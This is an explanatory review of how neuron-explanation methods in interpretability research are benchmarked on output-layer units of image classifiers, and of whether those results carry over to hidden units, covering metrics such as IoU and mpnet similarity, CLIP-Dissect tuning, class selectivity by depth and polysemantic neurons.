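# Whether final-layer neurons are representative of hidden units when interpretability methods are benchmarked

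## Background: units, explanations and the missing answer key

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. One branch attaches short descriptions to the parts of a network, such as "dog faces" or "text about money", to say which inputs activate each part. Software can now write these descriptions for thousands of neurons in minutes. Checking them is harder because it requires neurons whose function is already known. Researchers usually find these in the last layer of an image classifier, where every neuron stands for one named class. But nobody needs software to describe those neurons. The software is meant for the unnamed neurons in earlier layers, and how far results from the last layer hold for them is an open question.

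### Layers and units

A neural network is a chain of layers of neurons. In each layer after the first, every neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. That number is the neuron's activation, and when it is high, people say the neuron is active or fires. The tutorial *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) uses a toy network with three neurons in the input layer, seven in a single hidden layer and three in the output layer. Industrial networks can have millions of neurons across many hidden layers.

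In a classifier, each output neuron corresponds to one class, and the network assigns an input to the class whose neuron has the highest activation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines this rule formally. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the output layer as a linear projection of the last hidden layer, in which each output neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations. This is enough to tell the classes apart because the hidden layers have already rearranged the data. In a language model, each output neuron corresponds to a token, which is a word or word fragment, and the tokens with the most active neurons are the candidates for the next token.

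Researchers describe other parts of a network besides neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input. A neuron is the simplest case. A channel of a convolutional network, which applies one filter at every position of an image, also counts if researchers average its grid of activations into one number. Other units include directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activations into many components, few of them active at once. Attention heads, which are larger components of language models, are not units because they do not produce a single number.

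For benchmarking, the most important difference between output units and hidden units (those in any layer before the last) is that only output units have a label that fixes what they should represent. That label is the name of the unit's class or token.

Hidden units differ from one another, though. Those in the penultimate layer, the last hidden one, feed the output units directly. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, this is the block called layer4 in code. Its 2,048 channels feed 1,000 output units when the network is trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Units in earlier layers tend to respond to simpler things. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) restricts its main experiments to the deeper layers because early layers mostly capture features such as colour and texture.

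Units other than outputs can also have human labels. In a concept bottleneck model, training pushes the neurons of one intermediate layer to match human annotations. Oikarinen and colleagues trained such a model on photographs of birds with 112 annotated attributes, such as wing colour, and its neurons predicted the attributes with 96.75% accuracy. They also fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a frozen network's activations that detect a labelled concept, and these reached 89.76% on the same attributes. Both are concept-labelled units, because human labels define what they should represent, whether they are part of the network or fitted to its activations. Constructed units differ because the experimenter builds in their function and so knows it without a training label.

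Papers in this literature use layer names loosely. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, call the layer of class neurons "last", "final" or "output". They call layer4 the second to last layer, and their "later layers" are hidden ones. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), "later layer neurons" covers two hidden layers, layer4 of ResNet-50 and layer 11 of a vision transformer. The "deeper layers" of Zaigrajew and colleagues are avgpool in the ResNets and layers called encoder and norm in two transformers. In a ResNet, avgpool averages each layer4 channel into one number, so scores for "layer4" and "avgpool" can concern the same units. The "later" and "deeper" layers in these papers exclude the neurons that carry class labels, although readers could easily assume otherwise.

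### What an explanation commits to

In this field, an explanation is a short description of which inputs activate a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues define its goal as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. By this definition, the explanation "dog" means that pictures of dogs activate the unit and pictures without dogs do not. People often check only one of these claims, as the scores below show.

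Another kind of explanation describes how a unit's activation affects the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues call such explanations output-based and consider them equally important, but set them aside, as do most existing benchmarks. The name can be confusing here, because an output-based explanation can describe a hidden unit, and nearly all the tests on output units concern input-based explanations.

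Explanation methods produce the text. A common approach starts from the inputs that activate the unit most. For language models, the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes how Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 text samples that strongly activated a neuron and had it write the explanation. For vision models, CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on pictures and captions to score how well each word matches each image, then picks the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations. An evaluation metric is a formula that scores a finished explanation against the unit. An experiment can test explanation methods with a fixed metric, or test metrics on explanations already known to be good or bad. The two kinds of experiment are easy to confuse because both may use output units.

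### Two vectors and five scores

Evaluation begins with a probing dataset, a set of inputs on which to observe the unit. Running the network on these inputs gives the activation vector, which lists the unit's activation on each one. The concept vector lists whether the concept in the explanation is present in each input. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published evaluations amount to comparing these two vectors.

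The activation vector is easy to compute, since it takes one pass through the network per input. The concept vector is harder to obtain. Its entries may come from dataset labels, human raters, or another model's predictions. With human raters, each entry is the share of raters who saw the concept. Some researchers instead generate new images from the explanation and count those as the inputs that contain the concept.

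Several metrics need yes-or-no values. The usual step is to count the unit as active on some top fraction of inputs, such as the 5% with the highest activations, and to count the concept as present where its entry is at least 0.5. Write A for the number of inputs on which the unit is active, C for the number that contain the concept, and B for the number where both hold. Then:

- Recall = B / A, the share of active inputs that contain the concept.
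- Precision = B / C, the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit is active.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = B / (A + C − B).
- F1 = 2B / (A + C), which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank explanations in the same order. Pearson correlation does not require an activation threshold. For each input, it multiplies the activation's deviation from its mean by the concept entry's deviation from its mean. It then averages these products and divides by the product of the two standard deviations, giving a value from −1 to 1.

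These definitions follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the unit's activity as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. Other papers treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps precision and recall. For example, the precision that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2015 is called recall here. Precision and recall figures from different papers should therefore be compared only after checking which convention each paper follows.

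An example from the same paper shows how much the scores can disagree. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit is active only on pets, so its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The scores for four candidate explanations are below. Oikarinen and colleagues list recall, precision and IoU; the F1 and Pearson values are calculated from the formulas above.

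| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

"Animal" gets full recall because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. Recall doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, since they don't activate the unit. "Dog" gets full precision although it misses the cat. An explanation that is too broad can therefore score as well as the correct one on recall, and one that is too narrow can do so on precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on IoU and F1.

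The entry for "animal" is undefined because every picture shows an animal, so the concept vector is constant and its standard deviation is zero. If we add six pictures of furniture, none of which activates the unit, the correlation becomes 0.58, even though the unit and the explanation have not changed. Any score of this kind therefore depends on the probing dataset as well as the unit and the explanation.

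Recall is common partly because it needs concept labels only for the active inputs. A crowd study can therefore show raters the few pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether the explanation fits them. Raters would accept "animal" for the pets unit. Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of error into two sanity checks for metrics, and recall fails one.

### Why hidden units have no answer key

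A metric can measure how well a given explanation fits a unit, but it is much harder to determine what the right explanation would have been. Training compares the network's outputs with labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The labels don't specify what any hidden unit should represent. In the worked example of *Introduction to Computer Vision*, each hidden unit makes one straight cut through the space of inputs, and the output layer combines the cuts. A cut can be useful to the output layer without corresponding to any word. The hidden neurons in the toy network of *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* have labels only because the reader is meant to imagine them.

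Many hidden units may have no single correct text explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues give two reasons: some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and some respond to graphical patterns that have no name.

One attempt to supply the missing answer key is MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of human descriptions of hidden units. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) measured how closely the output of several explanation methods matched these descriptions, and found that describing every unit with the single word "depictions" scored higher than all of them. The paper attributes this to noise and disagreement among the annotators, and concludes that the dataset cannot serve as ground truth for comparing methods.

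An easier substitute is to take the best-fitting label from a list. To get "correct" concepts for layer4 units, Oikarinen and colleagues gave each unit the class or superclass label with the highest IoU, counting the top 0.5% of activations as active. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to test how metrics respond to damaged labels. It does not establish that the label is what the unit represents, since a better description may lie outside the list. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem because their true quality can be computed only on synthetic models, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The synthetic model used in that paper has 16,384 feature directions that its designers fixed in advance.

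Output units seem to solve this problem. The unit for "sea lion" should respond to sea lions, so a method that answers "sea lion" is right. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) calls this a common approach and applies it to the first 100 output units of a ResNet-50. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that class names are good descriptions of output units. It compared images generated from class names with control photographs. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the generated image of a unit's own class activated the unit more than the control photograph did in 98% of pairs on average, compared with 47% for images of randomly chosen classes.

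Still, the class name records what the unit was trained to respond to, and what it actually responds to has to be measured. The two differ in the concept-labelled units above, where roughly one in ten of the linear probes' judgements disagreed with the label. Kopf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the accuracy tests in earlier papers work only for output units and a fixed set of labels. So the answer key is fairly reliable, but it covers output units, which least need explaining.

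### Accuracy, methods and metrics

A researcher who tests on output units hopes that the results will transfer to hidden units. Those results could be a method's absolute accuracy, the ranking of explanation methods, or the ranking of evaluation metrics. Evidence that one of these transfers is not necessarily evidence that the others do.

Output units would be representative in the strongest sense if absolute accuracy carried over to hidden units, so that a method that names 90 in 100 output units correctly would also give good descriptions of about 90 in 100 hidden units. Someone auditing a network would want this figure because it indicates how far to trust a given description. It is also the hardest to check, because "correct" has no agreed meaning for a hidden unit and the checker has to rely on a score such as correlation.

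A test on output units could rank explanation methods correctly even if it misjudges their accuracy on hidden units. Suppose that method X names 90% of output units correctly and method Y 70%, but on hidden units they give good descriptions for only 40% and 30%. The output test would badly overstate the quality of both methods on hidden units, but it would still correctly rank X above Y. However, the ranking is not guaranteed to hold. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that different methods may do better on different types of neurons. It suggests that methods based on Network Dissection, which match units against a fixed set of labelled concepts, might do better on lower layers than they did on layer4.

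The evaluation metric that best separates right from wrong explanations on output units may not be the best one for hidden units. Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics on units with known concepts: output units of image and language models, bottleneck neurons and linear probes. They caution that output units may be "systematically different from other units we are interested in", including hidden units, and so advise against relying too heavily on the result. They are more confident in their sanity checks, which they also ran on hidden units and supported with theory.

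Their doubt applies to explanation methods as well as metrics. A metric's only inputs are the two vectors, so its ranking can change only if those vectors behave differently, for example because hidden units are active more often. An explanation method also has to produce a description of the unit. The right description of an output unit is its class name, usually a common noun that any vocabulary contains, but a hidden unit may need a phrase, a list of unrelated things, or a description of a pattern that nobody has named.

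## How explanation methods are tested on output units

Every output unit has a class name, so a researcher can hide the name, run an explanation method on the unit, and compare the description with the name. Oikarinen and Weng introduced this test in the CLIP-Dissect paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, and later authors cite them for it. They used it to compare explanation methods and to choose settings for their own method, which they then ran on hidden units.

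### The test and the case for it

The experimenter starts with a classifier, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and records how strongly each output unit responds to a set of probing images. The explanation method gets the images and the activations but not the name of the unit's class. For the unit whose class is "sea lion", it might return "seals". The experimenter scores that answer, does the same for the other 999 units, and averages the scores.

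The simplest score is exact match, or top-1 accuracy, which is the share of units whose description is the class name itself. It counts a near miss such as "seals" as wrong, just like an unrelated word such as "teapot". Oikarinen and Weng report accuracy only when a method picks from a list that contains the class names, because a method that writes freely is unlikely to produce the exact class name.

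They also use a score that gives partial credit. A sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, encodes both the description and the class name. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 for identical texts and lower for less related ones. They use two encoders, CLIP's text encoder and mpnet.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. A weak variant of CLIP-Dissect named only 15.9% of ResNet-50's output units correctly when the candidate labels were the 1,000 class names. When the candidates were 20,000 common words, it still scored 0.62 on CLIP similarity and 0.28 on mpnet similarity, according to the notebooks Oikarinen and Weng published with their code. An mpnet score near 0.28 therefore suggests mostly poor labels. Good and poor labels score closer together on CLIP similarity, so most of the comparisons below use mpnet.

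Oikarinen and Weng argue that testing on output units is objective because nobody has to judge whether a description fits. It also costs less, since it needs only the class names, while their crowd study of hidden units needed three paid raters per unit. They also argue that the class name reflects the unit's real function, whereas human raters usually see only the few images that activate a unit most. This second argument assumes that the unit has learned its class. The assumption is reasonable but not exact, since the ResNet-50 in their experiments classifies 76% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

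### How CLIP-Dissect labels a unit

CLIP-Dissect needs a network, a set of probing images and a list of candidate words. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The procedure is:

1. Encode every probing image and every candidate word with CLIP, and take the inner product of each image vector with each word vector. This gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each word, and each entry shows how well the word fits the image.
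2. Run the same images through the network to get the unit's activation vector, averaging the grid if the unit is a convolutional channel.
3. Compare the unit's activation vector with each column of the table, and label the unit with the word whose column matches best.

This requires no labelled images, but it does require a formula for how well a column matches. Oikarinen and Weng tried four such formulas, which they call similarity functions. Plain cosine similarity compares the two vectors over all images. It is the weak variant mentioned above, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. "Rank reorder" checks whether the most activating images rank in the same order for the word and the unit. The other two are weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) and a softer version called SoftWPMI.

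For a word t and a unit k,

WPMI(t, k) = log p(t | Bₖ) − λ log p(t)

Here Bₖ is the set of images that activate unit k most, and p(t | Bₖ) is the probability that t describes all of them. For each image, CLIP divides probability among the words on the list, and WPMI multiplies the probabilities of t over the images. The term p(t) is the average of p(t | Bⱼ) over all units j in the layer, and it penalises words that fit many units. "Animal" may fit the sea lion unit's images as well as "sea lion" does, but it also fits hundreds of other units. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

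This penalty suits an output layer particularly well because nearly every unit there has a different correct label. In a hidden layer, several units may respond to the same thing, and the penalty then counts against the correct label for all of them.

WPMI is sensitive to stray images, since one probability near zero pulls the whole product towards zero. SoftWPMI gives each image x a weight w(x), the assumed probability that the image belongs in Bₖ, and replaces log p(t | Bₖ) with the sum over images of

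log(1 + w(x) · (p(t | x) − 1))

The weight falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and all other images get zero. With a weight of 1, the expression is log p(t | x), which has no lower limit. With a weight of 0.97, it can't fall below log 0.03, or about −3.5, which limits the effect of any one image with a low p(t | x). This limit matters on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, so at least half of an output unit's top 100 images must show something other than its class.

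### How much the candidates and the images contribute

The table gives CLIP-Dissect's results on the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, all with SoftWPMI. Broden, made for Network Dissection, is a collection of images with pixel-level labels for about 1,200 concepts. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes. Dashes mark combinations without a reported score.

| Probing images | Candidate list | Top-1 accuracy | mpnet similarity |
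|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 1,000 class names | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | – | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation | 10,000 common words | – | 0.47 |
| ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | – | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation | Broden labels | – | 0.42 |
| Broden | 1,000 class names | 70.5% | – |
| Broden | 20,000 common words | – | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 class names | 46.2% | – |
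| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | – | 0.37 |

Replacing the 20,000 common words with the class names raises CLIP-Dissect's mpnet similarity from 0.53 to 0.97, with the same units, images and algorithm. This increase is larger than the gap between CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words and the rival method MILAN, which scored 0.28. Part of the increase arises because a list of single words has no entry for "great white shark". Using the class names guarantees that the right answer is among the candidates, but nobody can draw up such a list for hidden units. The 0.53 is therefore a better guide than the 95.0% to how CLIP-Dissect performs when the answers are unknown.

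A longer list of common words helps, but so does choosing the words well. The roughly 1,200 Broden labels did as well as 3,000 common words.

CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on output units also depends on the probing images. With the class names as candidates, accuracy drops from 95.0% to 46.2% when CIFAR-100 replaces ImageNet, though random guessing would give only 0.1%. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed units and 22 of 59 bird units. It labelled two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, because it compares patterns of activation and doesn't need an example of the concept. But the best results do depend on images that show what the unit responds to. The experimenter already knows which images those are for an output unit, but has to find out for a hidden unit.

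A fair comparison of two methods should give both the same list of labels and the same images. The ImageNet comparison doesn't, because Network Dissection's score of 0.30 comes from Broden images, while the CLIP-Dissect score with Broden labels comes from ImageNet images. Oikarinen and Weng also compared the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories, and gave both methods Broden's images and labels. CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of the units correctly (155 of 267) and Network Dissection 43.82% (117 of 267). This is good evidence for CLIP-Dissect, because Network Dissection had the advantage of Broden's pixel labels.

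Accuracy excludes the other 98 output units because Broden has no label for their classes. On mpnet similarity, which covers all 365 units, the lead shrinks to 0.70 against 0.67. In a hidden layer, nobody knows which units lack a correct label in Broden, so they can't be excluded.

### How output units shaped the labels of hidden units

Oikarinen and Weng also used output units to tune their method. WPMI has three settings: the number of images in Bₖ, the penalty λ, and a number that controls how strongly CLIP's scores are concentrated on the top-scoring words. They chose 28 images, 0.6 and 2 because these values gave the best results on the output units of ResNet-50. They report WPMI's scores on the same units, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

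They then chose among the four similarity functions by the same test. Averaged over four sets of probing images, top-1 accuracy was 76.8% for SoftWPMI, 68.4% for rank reorder, 61.2% for WPMI and 10.4% for plain cosine similarity. They used SoftWPMI for all their other experiments, including those on hidden layers. The mpnet similarity scores were closer, averaging 0.453 for SoftWPMI and 0.448 for WPMI, and WPMI scored slightly higher with ImageNet's validation images.

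Plain cosine similarity also seems safe to reject for hidden units. In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng show that cosine similarity adequately described only one of eight hidden units for which SoftWPMI gave good labels. The finer settings, such as the use of 28 images, have no such support. Twenty-eight may be a sensible number for an output unit whose class has 50 images in the probing dataset, but a hidden unit could have thousands of relevant images if it responds to stripes, or five if it responds to something rare.

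These choices have spread with the code, where the SoftWPMI settings are the defaults. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies the original implementation across the layers of vision transformers, with only minor changes to support other models. It also adds a threshold that discards labels with low similarity scores.

The CLIP-Dissect paper's evidence for hidden units consists mainly of human ratings and of pictures that show labels next to each unit's most activating images. Two evaluators rated 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks. They judged whether each unit's description matched its ten most activating images, with "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng report this as a good match for 65.5% of the units, but the average includes half marks, so it is not exactly the share of units with good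 labels. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and one said "yes" where the other said "no" for only 2.4%.

CLIP-Dissect's 65.5% on hidden units isn't directly comparable with its 95.0% on output units, because the hidden units' labels came from 20,000 words and the output units' labels from a list of class names. The evaluators of the hidden units also saw only the top images, so they could accept labels that were too broad. They didn't rate any other method, so their ratings don't show whether CLIP-Dissect's lead over other methods on output units holds on hidden units. The later crowd study didn't compare methods either. Its raters gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words.

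One appendix experiment does compare methods on hidden units. For each image, it takes the description of the layer4 unit that contributed most to the network's answer and uses it to predict the image's class. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions gave the best predictions, but the experiment favors descriptions that resemble class names, so it partly repeats the output test.

### Methods that need activation maps

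Some explanation methods need a convolutional channel's grid of activations, which shows where in the image the channel is active. A classifier's output units have no such grid. For example, Network Dissection keeps the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations and measures their overlap (IoU) with the outline of each labelled concept. MILAN, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units, describes the image regions where a unit is most active.

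*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* leaves MILAN out of its output-layer comparison for this reason. Yet Oikarinen and Weng report a MILAN score for ResNet-50's output layer, the 0.28 mentioned above. The notebook that computes this score doesn't run MILAN but reads its finished descriptions from a file, selects those for the output layer and compares them with the class names. It does not record which image regions MILAN used. Without a grid, the obvious guess is that MILAN used the whole image.

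Output units don't provide the location information that MILAN was built to use, so the 0.28 is weak evidence about MILAN's quality on convolutional channels. Testing on output units also favors CLIP-Dissect, which averages activations over all positions in every layer. Oikarinen and Weng call this its main limitation compared with earlier work, but the test can't reveal it because an output unit has only one activation per image.

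*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduced INVERT and compared it with Network Dissection on output units. INVERT labels each unit with the concept that has the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT labeled between 73.2% and 86.9% of the units correctly, and Network Dissection only about 19%. To run Network Dissection on these classifiers, Bykov and colleagues had to make concept outlines from the rectangular boxes that come with ImageNet. They also tested two segmentation networks, whose output units, unlike those of the classifiers, produce a map for each image. On these networks, Network Dissection scored 95.06% and 95.24%, and INVERT 98.77% and 95.24%.

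The segmentation networks also had far fewer classes, 80 and 20 instead of 1,000, so the maps may not fully explain the difference in scores. Still, the gap between 95% on one kind of output unit and 19% on another clearly shows that the method's score depends on something other than how well it describes units in general. INVERT's own scores also need careful interpretation because it uses the class labels of the probing images, so a unit that ranks the images of its class above all others gets the right name almost automatically.

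### Free-text methods and looser matches

Exact match is impractical for methods that write free text, so researchers have loosened the test in different ways. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* takes the 50 images that most activate a unit, keeps the 36 most similar to one another, arranges them in a grid and asks GPT-4V what they have in common. It counted 99 of the first 100 output units of a ResNet-50 as interpretable, compared with 11 for FALCON, a rival method that draws its words from a large collection of captioned images.

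Those numbers reflect coverage more than accuracy. FALCON explains only units that pass a threshold, so most of its 89 failures may be units for which it gave no answer. The descriptions that counted as successes include exact class names, broader categories and related concepts. FALCON described the units for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead all as "sharks", and the unit for electric ray as "spotted creatures". These descriptions are too broad by the standard of the previous section, since "sharks" doesn't distinguish the three shark units from one another. The sample is also narrow, because ImageNet's class list begins with several hundred animals.

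For the class "tench", a freshwater fish, one description was "people holding fish", which exact match would reject. But if the photographs of tench mostly show anglers with their catch, the unit may well respond to the anglers too, and the description would then be more accurate than the class name.

In *Describe-and-Dissect*, an earlier version of *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) kept the similarity scores. Their method captions the images that most activate a unit, has a language model summarise the captions into candidate descriptions, and picks the candidate whose generated images activate the unit most. It scored 0.46 on mpnet similarity, against 0.28 for MILAN. They left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because, they argued, a candidate list that may contain the class name gives a method an unfair advantage.

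Based on the published numbers, CLIP-Dissect would beat the method it is compared with when using a list of 20,000 words (0.53) and lose to it when using a list of 3,000 (0.42). The test can't show which method is better until someone decides which list is fair.

In a more recent comparison of seven methods, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the ranking also depends on the label set. On the output units of ResNet-50, the paper's own method, SIEVE, leads CLIP-Dissect on mpnet similarity by 0.455 to 0.446 when both choose from 3,000 common words, but CLIP-Dissect leads by 0.454 to 0.445 with Broden's labels. Leads of about 0.01 on this test mean little, because the paper's figures for Network Dissection, MILAN and two versions of CLIP-Dissect are each about 0.03 higher than those Oikarinen and Weng report for what appear to be the same set-ups.

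Ji and colleagues depart from the original practice by checking their settings on two layers. SIEVE labels a unit only if its strong activations exceed its typical ones by a set factor, and they test five values of that factor on both output and penultimate units. The value they chose, 10, gave the best mpnet similarity on output units and the best score on penultimate units, although all the differences were small. They state that similarity to class names cannot assess descriptions of penultimate units. For those units, they generate images from each description and count how many activate the unit about as strongly as its top 1% of probing images.

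## How output and hidden units differ in what activates them

An output unit signals one class, usually a kind of object, that appears in a small share of images. A hidden unit may respond to several things, or to a colour or a texture, and it may be active on most images. Researchers often take their hidden units from the layer just before the output, where these differences are smaller than in earlier layers.

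### The training target

A classifier turns the activations of its output units into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_c is the activation of the output unit for class c, the probability of that class is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all classes. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class. Its derivative with respect to z_c is p_c − 1 when c is the correct class and p_c when it is not. Training moves each activation against its derivative, so photographs of sea lions push the "sea lion" unit up, and photographs of the other 999 ImageNet classes push it down. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, left the output layer out of their study of class-selective units because it is class-selective by definition.

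The softmax also makes the output units compete, because the probabilities sum to 1 and one class can gain only if others lose. The probabilities depend only on the differences between activations on the same image, so adding 5 to every z leaves every p unchanged. Training therefore controls how the sea lion unit compares with the other output units on a given photograph, but it controls less directly how the unit's activation varies between photographs, which is the comparison that explanation methods use. Kopf and colleagues found that output units respond more to their own class, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee a clean ranking of images.

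For a penultimate unit j with weight w_cj to each class c, the derivative of the loss is

Σ_c w_cj (p_c − y_c)

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Nothing in this expression names a concept for unit j. The push on the unit depends on its weights to all the classes, and those weights change during training too. The unit can end up serving one class or two hundred.

In language models, even output units are less directly linked to their names. Each output unit is named for the next token it predicts, so the unit for "York" should be active on text that ends in "New", whether or not "York" has appeared. A correct description of what activates the unit would have to mention "New", but a benchmark that accepts only "York" would count that description as wrong.

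### Class selectivity by depth

One way to compare layers is to measure how strongly each unit prefers one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience for this:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its most activating class, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. At 0.35, the unit is about twice as active on its most activating class as on the rest.

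Morcos and colleagues measured the index in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose with depth in both. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) used a different index and found a similar pattern, with no class selectivity in the shallow layers, about 5% of neurons "quite class selective" in the third convolutional layer, and most of the selective neurons in deeper layers.

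Selectivity also depends on the network's design. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced selectivity in the networks Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Leavitt and Morcos found a mean index of 0.35 in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and 0.22 in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. But Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that 1,487 of 2,239 tested units scored above 0.9 in the penultimate layer of AlexNet, which predates batch normalisation. A comparison of output and hidden units in one network may therefore not hold in another.

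Hidden units also become less like output units during training, except near the output. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the class selectivity index in ResNet-50s from the start of training on ImageNet. The index rose sharply in every block of layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next three to five epochs, it fell in the earlier blocks but stayed high in the last block, layer4.

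Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective hidden units by adding a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In the ResNet-18, a penalty that cut the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. The index could have fallen because the network spread each class preference over several units, so they also searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity, and that maximum fell too. Hidden units can therefore lose much of their class preference without reducing accuracy, but a classifier would stop working if its output units lost theirs.

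### From colours to objects

A hidden unit that isn't selective for a class may respond to something simpler, such as colour. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* reports that colour selectivity is greater in shallow layers and class selectivity is greater in deeper ones. The 2017 Network Dissection study found that units in deeper layers match human-labelled concepts more closely, and Morcos and colleagues cite this finding as consistent with their own result.

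The difference in level causes errors that a test on output units can't detect. In the CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng show units from the first layer of a ResNet-152. CLIP-Dissect labelled one of them "zebra" although it probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" although "blue" would be closer. Human annotators made the second mistake too. A third unit responds to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed. A unit in the output layer that responds to zebras is very likely the zebra unit, so a bias towards naming whole objects wouldn't cause errors there.

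In two networks labelled by CLIP-Dissect, units were hardest to describe in the middle layers, not in those farthest from the output. The two evaluators in the CLIP-Dissect paper rated its labels for ResNet-50 at 0.815 out of 1 in the first layer, 0.670 in layer1, 0.550 in layer2, 0.640 in layer3 and 0.695 in layer4. In the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the lowest score was 0.410, in layer3. Colours and objects have common names, but the middle layers probably respond to features in between that don't.

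Late hidden units can also respond to different kinds of concepts than the output classes do. Oikarinen and Weng found that the most interpretable late units in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet tended to respond to places such as kitchens and highways, although ImageNet's labels mostly name objects.

### Several concepts in one unit

An output layer has one unit per class, so no unit has to represent two classes. A hidden layer has a fixed width, and the network may benefit from representing more features than the layer has units. Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks do this by giving each feature a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with the others. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the features occur together. In this arrangement, called superposition, a single neuron contributes to several directions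 and is therefore polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features.

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic units, so observing such a unit doesn't prove superposition. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe neuron 136 in layer4 of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the most activating images would call it a skiing unit. Neuron 140 in the same layer is closer to having a single concept, but different kinds of birds activate it to different degrees.

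Oikarinen and colleagues describe a common model of polysemantic units in which a unit is active if any one of its concepts is present. Under this model, an explanation that names only one concept is too specific, like "dog" for the hypothetical pets unit. A method that returns one word could describe that unit correctly with "pet", which covers both cats and dogs, but it can't correctly describe neuron 136 because no common word covers both skis and dogs.

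It is unclear how many hidden units are like this. In the CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng estimated that 20% to 30% of units in two ResNets have no simple explanation. They based this figure on a cutoff in CLIP-Dissect's own similarity score, chosen so that the labels of units above it had an average human rating of at least 0.75. A unit can fall below the cutoff because it is polysemantic, because it responds to a pattern without a name, or because CLIP-Dissect missed a good label, so the estimate is useful as a warning but doesn't measure polysemanticity.

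### What people recognise in the two kinds of unit

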